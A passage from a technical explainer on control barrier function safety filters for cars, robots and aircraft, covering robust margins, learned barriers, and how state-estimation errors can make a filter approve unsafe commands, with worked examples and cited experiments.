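The limit at the new boundary is −5 m/s², so full braking is again sufficient. The car now needs 11.1 m of room at 10 m/s instead of 10 m and has to stop coasting at 22.2 m instead of 20 m. These larger distances apply on level roads too. The tutorial *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) states a robust condition of this kind for disturbances with a known bound.

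Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the margin the filter needs. The first uses a disturbance observer, which estimates the current disturbance by comparing the predicted motion with the actual motion. The filter then needs a margin only for the error in that estimate. On a steady slope this error soon becomes small, but after a sudden change it can be large until the observer adjusts. Most early observers could handle only disturbances that act through the same channel as the command, as a slope does for the car. The second way is to learn the model error from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The filter then keeps a larger margin where data are scarce. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, and the method scales poorly to systems with many variables.

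### Constraints that conflict

A second barrier function adds a second inequality to the quadratic program, and there may be no command that satisfies both, even if each is reasonable on its own. Suppose another vehicle is following at the same speed, almost touching the car's rear bumper, and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². To avoid being hit from behind, the car must keep *u* at −2 or above. At 14 m from the obstacle, the barrier function for the front requires *u* to be −3 or below. The car's brakes can meet either condition, but no value of *u* meets both, so the program has no solution.

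The designer can rank the constraints and let the solver violate the less important one. The car would then avoid hitting the obstacle even if that meant being pushed from behind at low relative speed. This is often sensible, but the filter guarantees only the highest-ranked constraint.

The filter could also prevent the conflict by acting earlier. If the car never needs to brake harder than 2 m/s², it can satisfy both conditions, so *h* = *d* − *v*²/4 would be a suitable barrier function while the other vehicle is there. It requires 25 m of room at 10 m/s. The joint set is easy to find in this example, but in general the designer has to compute a control invariant set for all the constraints at once, which is the computationally demanding problem that separate barrier functions seemed to avoid. Zhao and colleagues also point to the number of constraints in groups of robots, where every pair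 may need its own barrier function, so twenty robots could need 190.

### Learning a barrier function

All of these remedies require someone to find a suitable *h*, which Guerrier and colleagues name as a main limitation of the method. A neural network can be trained to represent *h*. Training typically penalises the network if *h* is negative in a state labelled safe or positive in a state labelled unsafe, or if no available command meets the barrier condition in a sampled state with positive *h*. The labels may come from a simulator or from recordings of an expert who stayed safe.

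A low training error only shows that the network meets these requirements in most of the sampled states. Zhao and colleagues note that learned barriers can fit their data well and still violate the condition on *ḣ*. The filter would then have no acceptable command in some states it considers safe. As with the networks trained for reachability, a verifier therefore has to prove, for every state with *h* ≥ 0, that the state is allowed and that some available command meets the condition.

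A common approach uses a bound on how fast the network's output can change. If the error is small at every point of a grid, and it can't change much between neighbouring points, then it is small everywhere. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Random sampling takes less computation and gives a statistical bound, but that bound allows a larger error in a small share of states, and a proposer might steer the machine into those states. Even a complete verification applies only to the model, region and actuator limits that the verifier assumed.

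He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, address both the learning error and the hard optimisation problem of discrete-time filters. An ordinary filter has to predict the next state and put it through the network for *h*. Their network directly estimates the combined function

$$q(x,u)=h(F(x,u)),$$

the value of *h* after command *u*. They restrict the network to a quadratic function of *u*, although it can depend on the state in any way. Finding the nearest acceptable command is then an easy convex problem, and the filter doesn't need a model of the motion while it runs. (He and colleagues give safe states negative values. The formulas here keep them positive.)

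To allow for learning errors, the safe set needs some slack. From every safe state, some command must lead to a state where *h* is at least λ. The car's *h* lacks this property, because on the boundary even full braking only keeps *h* at zero. Suppose that the learned function *q̂* differs from *q* by at most Δ everywhere in the region, and that the filter accepts a command if *q̂*(*x*, *u*) ≥ λ − Δ. From every safe state, at least one command passes, because some command has *q* ≥ λ and therefore *q̂* ≥ λ − Δ. Any command that passes has *q* ≥ λ − 2Δ, which is not negative if Δ ≤ λ/2. The next state is then safe, and the same argument applies there. A larger λ can also absorb a bounded error in the motion model, but it makes the safe set smaller.

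He and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that swings between elastic walls and has to stay within 0.15 radians of upright. They computed training values by solving a seven-step planning problem at tens of thousands of combinations of state and command. Then they ran three controllers for 50 steps from 551 starting points close to the boundary of the safe set. The table gives the share of runs without a violation and the computing time per step, from the preprint of *State-action control barrier functions* (2023).

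| Filter | Network imitating a planner | Reinforcement learning | Linear controller | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 36.7% | 57.0% | 0.02 ms |
| Ordinary learned barrier | 63.5% | 39.9% | 57.2% | 2.3–2.4 ms |
| State-action, quadratic, no slack | 70.1% | 47.2% | 65.5% | 0.9–1.1 ms |
| State-action, quadratic, with slack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.9–1.0 ms |
| State-action, unrestricted network, with slack | 96.9% | 92.2% | 94.6% | 2.0–3.0 ms |

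The ordinary learned barrier did almost nothing to keep the pendulum safe here, even though the pendulum could have stayed safe from every starting point. Most of the improvement came from the slack. Without it, the quadratic state-action filter still failed in 30% to 53% of runs. He and colleagues tested ordinary barriers only without slack, so the comparison is not quite fair to those barriers. The quadratic form explains the shorter computing time. It was also safer than the more flexible network, mainly because the solver didn't always find the best command for that network, according to He and colleagues. A planner that solved the full seven-step problem in every cycle was also safe in all runs, but took 38.5 ms of the 50 ms available.

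The 551 successful runs do not establish the guarantee, because they can't show that the learning error stays within the proof's limit for every state and command in the region. With λ set to 0.05, as in the test, that limit is 0.025. A pendulum with two state variables is also about the easiest case for bounding such an error, and the filter received the exact angle and speed at every step. He and colleagues leave larger systems to future work, along with learning *q* from experience when no model exists. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) takes up the model-free problem. Without a model, there are no exact values of *q* to compare the network with, so any bound on its error has to come from recorded transitions.

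## How a filter can approve a dangerous command on a wrong estimate

On a real car, the gap and speed in the barrier condition are estimates. If they are wrong, a filter can evaluate the condition correctly and still let the car drive into the obstacle, because the collision depends on the true gap and speed.

### From the estimate to the true state

Written out in full, the safety argument for a barrier filter is:

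1. The estimated state and the approved command satisfy the barrier condition.
2. Whenever the estimated state and a command satisfy the condition, the true state and that command satisfy it too.
3. If the true state and the command satisfy the condition at every moment, a machine that starts in the safe set stays there.
4. Therefore the machine stays in the safe set.

The filter establishes the first premise by computation in every cycle. The third premise is the theorem of Ames and colleagues, which also requires a correct model of the motion. Neither the computation nor the theorem supports the second premise, which connects the estimate to the machine.

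The connecting premise is trivially true when the filter has the exact state, which may be why it is easy to overlook. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that most versions of the barrier condition that allow for disturbances or unmodelled dynamics still assume the true state is available, although most real control systems work from an estimate. Wan and colleagues say their own result depends on the same assumption. A barrier filter's guarantee holds for every proposer only if the filter has the full state and a correct model.

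The premise can hold without a perfect estimate. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, study systems with linear dynamics and linear safety limits. For these, the state enters each barrier condition only through a single number *z*, and the condition has the form

$$z + Du + b \ge 0,$$

where *D* and *b* are known. The filter has an estimate *ẑ* in place of *z*. If *ẑ* is too high, the filter may approve a command that violates the true condition. If *ẑ* is too low, the filter is only more cautious than necessary. The designer therefore needs a bound in one direction: *ẑ* must never exceed *z* by more than a known amount ρ. A filter that demands *ẑ* + *Du* + *b* ≥ ρ then also satisfies the true condition, because replacing *ẑ* by *z* lowers the left side by at most ρ.

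*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves in a separate lemma, for another type of filter, that if the estimated state lies in a suitably chosen set, the true state lies in the safe set.

Whether an overestimate or an underestimate is dangerous depends on the quantity. For the braking car, overestimating the gap or underestimating the speed is dangerous. When the true gap is 14 m and the true speed is 10 m/s, the barrier condition with α(*h*) = *h* requires braking at 3 m/s². If the filter has the correct gap but an estimated speed of 8 m/s, it requires braking at only 0.25 m/s². An error can also be cautious for one constraint and dangerous for another. If a robot in a corridor estimates its position 20 cm too far to the left, it will keep too much distance from the left wall and too little from the right one.

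Mousavi and colleagues can calculate ρ because they assume exact linear dynamics, noiseless measurements and a known limit on the initial error. No comparable assumptions hold for cameras and neural networks. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, observe that the two networks they use to find vehicles and lane markings have no specification of their errors.

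### A constant error of six metres

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 14 m from the obstacle, but the estimated gap is 20 m. The filter approves a command to coast, which would be acceptable at 20 m, but at 14 m the car should already be braking at 3 m/s².

An error that lasts only one cycle of a tenth of a second does little harm. The car coasts to 13 m, the next estimate is correct, and the filter requires braking at 3.5 m/s² instead of 3.

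If the error persists, the estimated gap is always *d* + 6, and the filter keeps the car in the set

$$d + 6 - \frac{v^2}{10} \ge 0 .$$

At the moment of contact *d* is zero, and the inequality still allows any speed up to √60, or about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h). The car can hit the obstacle at that speed if the filter only checks stopping distances. In that case, the car coasts until the estimated gap is 10 m and the true gap is 4 m, then brakes fully. The barrier filter starts braking earlier. If the proposer always proposes as much acceleration as that filter allows, the car hits the obstacle after about 1.6 seconds at a little over 6 m/s. In both cases, the filter's inequality holds for the estimated gap until impact.

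If a car can brake at *b* m/s² and the filter overestimates the gap by a constant *e* metres, the filter's inequality can allow an impact at up to √(2*be*) m/s. Because of the square root, reducing the error reduces the impact speed less than proportionally. With braking at 5 m/s², an error of 6 m allows an impact at up to 7.7 m/s, and an error of 1 m still allows 3.2 m/s.

The filter also can't detect a constant error by comparing the change in the estimated gap with the speed, because the estimate still shrinks by 10 m every second, as it should at 10 m/s.

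Every component in this collision may have worked as specified, in which case testing each one separately would reveal no fault. The filter is required to output commands that satisfy the inequality for the estimate it receives, and it did. The brakes delivered the commanded deceleration. If the distance estimator's specification limits only its average error over a set of test images, a single error of 6 m doesn't violate it.

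*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the founder of the company STATE16, defines a "silent failure" as the system approving a command that would be unacceptable in the true state, or approving one without sufficient evidence about the state. An approval can therefore be a failure even if the car happens to stop in time. The review also notes that the barrier condition does not by itself determine whether the state estimate is valid.

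### Kinds of error

Very different kinds of estimation error can lead the filter to approve a dangerous command. The table gives one example of each for a car at 10 m/s, with α(*h*) = *h*. The last two columns show the highest acceleration that the filter permits and the highest that the barrier condition allows in the true situation.

| Kind of error | True situation | What the filter uses | Permitted | Allowed in truth |
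|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced object | Obstacle at 14 m | Obstacle at 20 m | 0 | −3 m/s² |
| Undetected object | Obstacle at 14 m | Empty road | +5 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| Wrong predicted motion | Stationary vehicle at 14 m | Vehicle at 14 m, moving away at 6 m/s | −1.2 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| Old data | Obstacle at 14 m | Obstacle at 17 m | −1.5 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| Object beyond sensor range | Obstacle at 14 m, fog limits range to 8 m | Empty road | +5 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
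| Quantity missing from the state | Obstacle at 20 m, wet road | Obstacle at 20 m, dry road | 0 | −2 m/s² |

**Misplaced and undetected objects.** A designer can protect the car against a misplaced obstacle by subtracting a margin *m* from every estimated gap. The filter then requires

$$u \le 5\left(\frac{\hat d - m - v^2/10}{v} - 1\right),$$

where *d̂* is the estimated gap. With *m* = 6 m and an estimate of 20 m, the limit is −3 m/s², which is what the true gap requires. The margin works for any error up to 6 m. It has to be large enough for the conditions, however. According to *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026), filters whose safety parameters don't adapt to the size of the estimation error can allow violations.

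The same margin does not help with an obstacle that the software has not detected. Filters usually apply one barrier condition to each object on a list, so for an undetected object there is no distance from which to subtract 6 m. Suppose the nearest object on the list is 100 m away. Even after subtracting the margin, *h* is 84 m and the filter permits full acceleration. The car hits the undetected obstacle at 10 m/s if it coasts, and at 15.5 m/s if the proposer outputs full acceleration.

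A margin is useful only if the error has a limit well below the distances at which the car normally operates, and a missed detection has no such limit. If the margin were large enough to cover the 86 m error from the undetected obstacle, the filter would have to treat a road that is clear for 100 m as if something were 14 m ahead, and the car would have to brake on every such road.

The proposer is unlikely to correct the mistake if it uses the same list of objects, because nothing on that list would make it brake either.

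**Wrong class or predicted motion.** The position of an object can be exactly right and the filter can still approve a dangerous command. If the obstacle is a vehicle moving at speed *w* that could brake at up to 5 m/s², it would travel another *w*²/10 metres before stopping, and a suitable barrier function is

$$h = d + \frac{w^2}{10} - \frac{v^2}{10} .$$

If the vehicle is stationary but the software estimates that it is moving away at 6 m/s, the filter adds 3.6 m of room that does not exist.

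Software often predicts motion from an object's class. It may assume, for instance, that a post stays still and a cyclist keeps riding. If it classifies a pedestrian at the kerb as a post, the estimated position is correct until the pedestrian steps into the road. A distance margin is then enough only if it covers how far the pedestrian can walk before the software changes its prediction.

At 10 m/s, a distance reading that is 0.3 seconds old overstates the gap to a stationary obstacle by 3 m. If the car needs 10 m to stop, a filter that checks only stopping distance would start to brake when the reading is 10 m and the true gap is 7 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at 5.5 m/s.

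Or includes this delay in a formula for the distance a robot needs:

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} + d_{\text{margin}},$$

where τ is the delay and *b* is the available deceleration. His hypothetical example is a warehouse robot at 1.2 m/s with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m. It needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m. If something blocks the sensors' view and the robot can rely on only 0.8 m of clear space, the filter should refuse the command.

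The formula accounts for a known processing delay, but not for a pallet that someone put in the aisle after the robot made its map. In Or's example, the map shows a clear aisle and the planner proposes a shortcut. The instruction "move to the target pallet" is harmless, so checking it reveals no problem, and the low-level controller may accept the command because it treats the map as valid. The map could be minutes or hours old, so correcting for a quarter-second delay would not help.

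**Objects beyond sensor range.** A car can brake only for obstacles within range of its sensors. With full braking at 5 m/s² and a range of *R* metres, it can stop for a stationary obstacle only at speeds up to √(10*R*) m/s. For a range of 30 m, the limit is 17.3 m/s, or 15.9 m/s if the car needs 0.3 seconds to respond. At 20 m/s, the car would need 40 m to stop, so it would already be outside the safe set when it first detected an obstacle at 30 m. Full braking would only reduce the impact speed to 10 m/s.

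Standard barrier filters assume that the value and gradient of *h* are available everywhere. Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, drop this assumption by multiplying the barrier condition by a factor that is one near the boundary and falls smoothly to zero as *h* rises to a threshold. Beyond the threshold, the filter leaves every command unchanged. They prove that the safe set is still forward-invariant, which makes sense because Nagumo's condition restricts commands only at the boundary.

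But their proof assumes no limit on the size of the command. A filter that can command any deceleration never has to act early, so the result does not depend on the stopping distance. For a car with real brakes, *h* can include the stopping distance, as in *h* = *d* − *v*²/10. To determine that *h* has fallen to a threshold δ, the sensors must then measure the obstacle at a distance of *v*²/10 + δ, so the required range still grows with the square of the speed.

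A designer knows the sensor's nominal range in advance and can limit the speed to suit it, but the perception system can miss an object at any distance. Fog makes it harder to tell whether an object was out of range or missed, because it shortens the range by an amount the software may not measure.

**Quantities missing from the state.** If the state contains only the gap and the speed, it is the same on a dry road as on a wet one that limits braking to 3 m/s². At a gap of 20 m, a filter designed for dry roads permits coasting on both, but on the wet road the car should already be braking at 2 m/s². This happens even though the estimates of the gap and speed are exact.

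*The Verification Gap in Networked Physical AI* (2026) gives a general form of the problem. If two situations have the same reduced description but require different decisions, a rule that uses only the description gives the same answer in both and must be wrong in one of them. A filter whose state omits road grip could always assume a wet road, which would be safe, but it would then refuse commands that are safe on a dry road. To get both cases right, the designer has to add road grip to the state and find a way to measure it. A learned encoder can create the same problem if it drops a quantity that matters for safety when compressing an image.

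Whether a road is open is another such quantity, because a closed lane can have the same gaps and speeds as an open one. *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 driverless taxis. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes robotaxis driving past signs that marked a ramp as closed. A filter that only kept the vehicles at a distance from other objects would have had no basis for stopping them at the signs, even if it had every object's position right.

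### Errors that last

Developers usually evaluate perception software one image at a time and report a score such as the share of objects it detects. Such a score does not show how long each error lasts, which can matter more for a moving machine than how often errors occur.

Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of images. The car is coasting at 10 m/s, 14 m from the obstacle, and processes ten images per second. After 0.4 seconds, or four images, it reaches the last point at which it can still stop. If misses are independent, the probability of missing the obstacle in all four images is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If the detector instead always recognises nine obstacles out of ten and never recognises the tenth, its accuracy on individual images is still 90%, but the probability of missing the obstacle in all four is 1 in 10.

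Misses are often closer to the second pattern, because consecutive images show the same object under almost the same conditions. An unusual shape looks unusual in all of them, weather lasts longer than the approach to the object, and smoke can stay in view for many seconds. Zoox recalled its driverless taxis' software in July 2026 because smoke might confuse the vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*).

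Miao and colleagues tested how weather affected a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The car used a braking rule based on the safe following distance to prevent collisions. They ran all 54 combinations of three road shapes, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of which had different amounts of fog and rain. All 54 runs were safe with the exact state from the simulator, but only nine were safe when neural networks estimated the state from camera images.

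Those nine were the runs in clear weather. In the other 45, the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The controllers and the braking rule were the same in both sets of runs, so the difference came from the estimates. In one image that Miao and colleagues show, the detector misses the vehicle ahead completely. They chose the five bad conditions for being extreme, so the result does not indicate how often such failures would happen in ordinary driving. It does show that a safety rule can work every time with the exact state but fail in every run with estimates made under some conditions.

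They then trained another network to estimate a range of possible states from each reading, and let the controller act on the riskiest state in that range. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe. The range contained the true state in 91.2% of test samples and missed it in 8.8%. If the misses occurred independently over time, only about one run in ten would get through even 25 samples without a miss. The much higher success rate suggests that the misses were concentrated in certain runs, that many did no harm, or both. In the logs of all 12 runs that stayed unsafe, the true state was outside the range.

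Errors can also last because of how software combines measurements over time. Many estimators correct their state estimate gradually, so an error at one moment carries over to the next. Suppose the 6 m error decays smoothly, falling to 2.2 m after one second and 0.8 m after two. With the barrier filter and a proposer that uses all the acceleration it is allowed, the true value of *h* after *t* seconds is

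$$h(t) = (4 - 6t)\,e^{-t}$$

until the filter demands full braking. It becomes negative after two-thirds of a second. Full braking starts after 1.7 seconds, when *h* is −1.1 m, and the car hits the obstacle at 3.4 m/s. An estimator that is guaranteed to converge to the right answer can therefore still converge too late.

The machine's own movements also affect the errors in its estimates. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that hides an object from its camera by reaching for it, so the view gets worse as the arm comes close to the object. If a car brakes late because of a wrong estimate, it gets closer to the obstacle at a higher speed than in any recording of careful driving. If the detector is tested only on images from such recordings, its score does not measure how well it works in the situations that its own errors create.

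Estimation errors that average zero can still lead a filter to approve a dangerous command. Suppose the true gap is 10.5 m, the speed is 10 m/s, and the estimate is equally likely to be 1 m too high or 1 m too low. Coasting for a tenth of a second would leave a gap half a metre shorter than the car's stopping distance. A filter that checks the stopping distance approves coasting when the estimate is 11.5 m and refuses it when the estimate is 9.5 m. The estimate is therefore always 1 m too high when the filter approves coasting, even though the average error over all estimates is zero. To assess a filter, engineers would need to know the error when it approves a command close to the boundary, not just the average over all images.

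### Collisions with chains and gates

Driverless cars on public roads have had accidents that may have begun with a wrong estimate. The following two recalls concern complete driving systems, so they are evidence about perception and its consequences, not about barrier filters.

In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because software released before 7 November 2024 could cause them to hit chains, gates and similar barriers, according to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025). Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025) reports that the company knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, which contains information Waymo had to submit, states that nobody was injured. All the affected vehicles had already received new software by 26 December 2024.

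By the time of the recall, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. A weakness that affects one uncommon kind of object may barely change an average over so many rides.

Waymo's recall does not establish that the detector missed an obstacle, though it could plausibly miss a chain across a road. The company, quoted in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update*, attributes the collisions to the way the software detected the object or the way it responded. The software may have missed some of the barriers, misjudged the position of others, or detected them correctly and failed to brake.

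NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another Waymo recall, in which cars on faster roads may slow down without stopping after they detect a flooded lane that may be impassable. A separate filter with a rule against entering flooded lanes could have corrected this response, because the flood was in the car's state estimate. The same filter could not have stopped a car for a chain that was missing from the estimate.

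## Filters that allow for estimation error

If engineers can bound the error in a state estimate, a filter can apply a stricter condition to each command than the estimate alone would require. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build this margin into the barrier condition. In the setting they consider, a learned function turns each camera image into a state estimate *x̂* within a distance ε of the true state *x*, where ε may vary from image to image.

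### The added terms

The ordinary barrier condition is *a*(*x*)·*u* + *b*(*x*) ≥ 0, where *a* measures how strongly the command *u* affects *h*, and *b* contains the terms that do not depend on *u*. The filter can evaluate *a* and *b* only at the estimated state, so it needs a bound on how much they could differ at the true state.

Dean and colleagues bound the difference with Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is its steepest slope anywhere in the region of interest, so a function with constant *L* changes by at most *L*ε over a distance ε. If *a* and *b* have the constants *L*<sub>a</sub> and *L*<sub>b</sub>, the left side of the condition can be lower at the true state than at the estimate by at most ε(*L*<sub>b</sub> + *L*<sub>a</sub>‖*u*‖). The filter subtracts this amount in advance:

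$$a(\hat x)\cdot u+b(\hat x)-\varepsilon\,\big(L_b+L_a\lVert u\rVert\big)\ge 0 .$$

Any command that passes the filter also meets the ordinary condition in the true state, which a filter using a wrong estimate could not otherwise guarantee. When ε is zero, the extra terms vanish.

The penalty on ‖*u*‖ is needed because an error in *a* does more harm with larger commands. If ε*L*<sub>a</sub> is larger than ‖*a*(*x̂*)‖, a stronger command never helps, because the estimate is too inaccurate to determine whether the command would raise or lower *h*.

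With several actuators, this penalty also turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, because ‖*u*‖ is the length of a vector and a constraint that contains it has a curved edge instead of a straight one. Constraints in a second-order cone program may require a linear expression to be at least as large as the length of a vector. (The points that satisfy *t* ≥ ‖*v*‖ form a cone.) The permitted region is still convex, so standard solvers find the nearest acceptable command reliably. With only one actuator, ‖*u*‖ is an absolute value, and two linear constraints can replace the one that contains it.

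Dean and colleagues also derive how much error the method tolerates. A command that meets the stricter condition exists if, in every safe state,

$$\varepsilon<\max\left\{\frac{\lVert a(x)\rVert}{2L_a},\;\frac{b(x)}{2L_b}\right\}.$$

Either the command influences *h* so strongly that a large enough command outweighs the error, or the machine would stay safe without any command. The calculation assumes that the actuators can deliver a command of any size.

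### A six-metre bound for the braking car

Suppose the car's speed is exact but its estimated gap may be wrong by up to 6 m in either direction. With α(*h*) = *h*, the gap enters *b* with a slope of one and does not enter *a*, so *L*<sub>b</sub> is 1 and *L*<sub>a</sub> is 0. The condition is then the same as subtracting a fixed margin of 6 m from the estimated gap, so at 10 m/s and an estimated gap of 20 m the filter again requires braking at 3 m/s². The true gap could be 14, 20 or 26 m, but the filter brakes equally hard because the estimate is 20 m in each case. A true gap of 14 m requires exactly this braking, whereas at 20 m the car could have coasted and at 26 m it could have accelerated at 3 m/s².

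Lipschitz constants make the filter more cautious when a slope varies. Suppose the gap is exactly 20 m, and the speed estimate of 10 m/s may be wrong by 0.5 m/s. At 10.5 m/s, the highest speed consistent with the estimate, the ordinary condition requires braking at 0.73 m/s². But *L*<sub>b</sub> has to cover the steepest slope at any speed the car can reach. If the car's top speed is 20 m/s, the measurement-robust filter requires braking at 1.3 m/s², nearly twice as much.

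With the 6 m bound on the gap, the condition requires more braking than the available 5 m/s² once the estimated value *ĥ* = *d̂* − *v*²/10 falls below 6 m. At 10 m/s, this happens when the estimated gap falls below 16 m. The test for tolerable error does not detect this problem because it assumes unlimited braking, so any gap error passes.

The car must then brake fully. Full braking does not meet the condition either, but it is safe because it keeps the true *h* constant whatever the estimate is, and *h* was not negative when the braking began, since every earlier command met the ordinary condition in the true state. The designer has to program this switch explicitly. Dean and colleagues instead mention the common practice of letting the solver violate the condition at a penalty. For the car, a small penalty would be dangerous. If the squared violation had a weight of 1 and the proposer's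 command was full acceleration just as *ĥ* reached 6 m at 10 m/s, the solver's command would be to brake at only 3.9 m/s².

Once full braking has stopped the car at an estimated gap of just under 6 m, no command meets the filter's condition, so the filter keeps the car parked even if the true gap is almost 12 m. The car could move closer only with a better estimate or a smaller error bound.

### A Segway driving towards a wall

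A Segway makes the actuator problem harder. It slows down by leaning back, and to lean back it first has to roll forward, so it can't simply brake at the boundary. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) therefore combined the added terms with a simulated fallback controller that balances the Segway upright. The filter predicts the path the Segway would take under this controller over the next second, and applies the barrier conditions to points along that path, not only to the present position. This accounts for how the Segway stops, but the safety theorem still assumes that some command meets all the stricter conditions, and they leave a general proof of that to future work.

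They tested the filter on a real Segway whose position had to stay below 2 m. A stereo camera with commercial tracking software estimated the position, and wheel encoders and an inertial sensor supplied the other three state variables so accurately that the filter treated them as exact. The bound on the position error was 0.4 m. A pilot drove the Segway at its maximum speed of 1 m/s towards a wall of boxes while the filter ran 250 times a second.

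On hardware, the standard filter kept the estimated position within the limit, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. The measurement-robust filter kept both positions within the limit. In simulation with a constant error of 0.4 m, the standard filter failed after three seconds and the robust one did not. The hardware comparison includes one reported run with each filter, so it shows that the computation is fast enough and the allowance for estimation error works as intended, but not how often either filter would fail.

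### Commands that are safe in every possible state

Instead of adding a penalty at the estimate, a filter can check all the states that the readings and error bounds leave possible. If *C* is this uncertainty set, the filter accepts only the commands in

$$U_{\text{common}}(C)=\bigcap_{x\in C}U_{\text{safe}}(x),$$

which are the commands that are safe in every state in *C*. For the car, the worst state is always the one with the shortest gap and the highest speed. If the estimates are 20 m and 10 m/s, with errors of up to 6 m and 0.5 m/s, the filter only has to check 14 m and 10.5 m/s, and it requires braking at 3.6 m/s². It needs no Lipschitz constants. A smaller uncertainty set can only enlarge the set of accepted commands, so better sensors make this filter less restrictive without changing the safety argument.

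*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) applies the idea to a neural network that estimates the state from sensor readings an attacker may have altered slightly. In each cycle, a verification program bounds the network's output over every reading the attacker could have altered into the one received. The filter widens these bounds by the network's ordinary error to get its uncertainty set. It then looks up the safety value *V* from a Hamilton–Jacobi computation. The filter approves the proposed command if it leads to a state with *V* ≥ 0 from every state in the set, even under the worst disturbance. Otherwise, it picks the command with the best worst-case outcome.

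That command may still have a negative worst outcome. Rober and colleagues prove that the true state nevertheless stays safe if the same direction of command is safe in all the possible states near the boundary. The same argument applies to the car's full braking. If more braking is better in every possible state, maximum braking is at least as good as whatever the true state requires, so the filter doesn't have to identify the true state. The proof covers machines with a single command, and the filter has to check during operation that the uncertainty set is small enough for the assumption to hold.

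In the main test of GUARDIAN, a simulated aircraft taxied at 5 m/s and had to stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. The network estimated the aircraft's position from images of 8 by 16 pixels. Without a filter, an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.021 steered the aircraft off the runway. GUARDIAN kept the aircraft on the runway and took about 0.03 seconds to compute in each 0.1-second cycle. For a few metres the uncertainty set extended beyond the edge of the runway, and the filter commanded a full right turn. None of 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the readings left the runway.

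Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with filters that add a penalty at the estimate. The test system had one state variable, one command and a sensor that was less accurate near the lower limit. GUARDIAN kept the system within its limits and was less restrictive than Dean and colleagues' filter, which used the same error bounds. A filter with one fixed error bound was equally cautious near both limits, and an adaptive version let the system cross the lower one. When Rober and colleagues doubled the sensor noise, Dean and colleagues' filter could no longer find a command that met its condition.

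### Steering around an obstacle

With one state variable, there is always an obvious safe direction. A robot driving straight at a pillar has two safe directions, and uncertainty about its position can make them conflict. The robot should steer left if the pillar is slightly to the right of its path, and right if the pillar is slightly to the left. When both cases are possible, there may be no steering command that works for both, and a set-based filter will slow or stop the robot.

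Two of GUARDIAN's three designers worked on this problem in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, published in August 2026. Their filter treats the two parts of the barrier condition differently:

$$\min_{s\in C} b(s)+a(\hat x)\cdot u\ge 0 .$$

The filter takes the worst value of *b* over the uncertainty set but evaluates the effect of the command only at the estimate. It therefore chooses the direction that would be right if the system were at the estimated position. This leaves a gap in the proof, because the command may have a different effect in the true state. After choosing a command, the filter can calculate whether the remaining margin covers this difference. The command is proven safe if it does, but has no guarantee otherwise.

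The researchers then trained a neural network to replace the minimum. Given the estimate and its error bound, the network outputs the amount to subtract from the ordinary condition. It first learns to imitate the exact calculation. Further training on simulated runs penalises violations in the true state, departures from the proposed command, and large subtractions. The learned filter is faster and less restrictive but has no formal guarantee.

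In the first test, a simulated point mass had to get past an obstacle with a radius of 25 cm while its proposer drove straight at the goal behind the obstacle. Each filter had 1,000 runs at each of six levels of position error, up to 0.5 m. Both new filters avoided every collision. GUARDIAN often failed to reach the goal within the 20-second limit when there was any error, and it also allowed collisions, which is unsurprising because no single direction of command is safe here. The duality filter, also set-based, mostly got past the obstacle, but slowly. The adaptive filter had no collisions up to an error of 0.2 m but failed increasingly often from 0.3 m.

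The next test used a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, too many for GUARDIAN's grid. The table shows results for 1,000 runs with position errors of up to 0.3 m. The robust filters subtract an allowance with two settings that engineers fix in advance. Both settings are 0.2 in robust filter 0.2 and 1.0 in robust filter 1.0.

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs out of time | Average time to goal | Computing time per step |
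|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0% | 4.33 s | 0.01 ms |
| Standard barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Robust 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Robust 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Adaptive robust | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Duality (set-based) | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case *b* | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Learned | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

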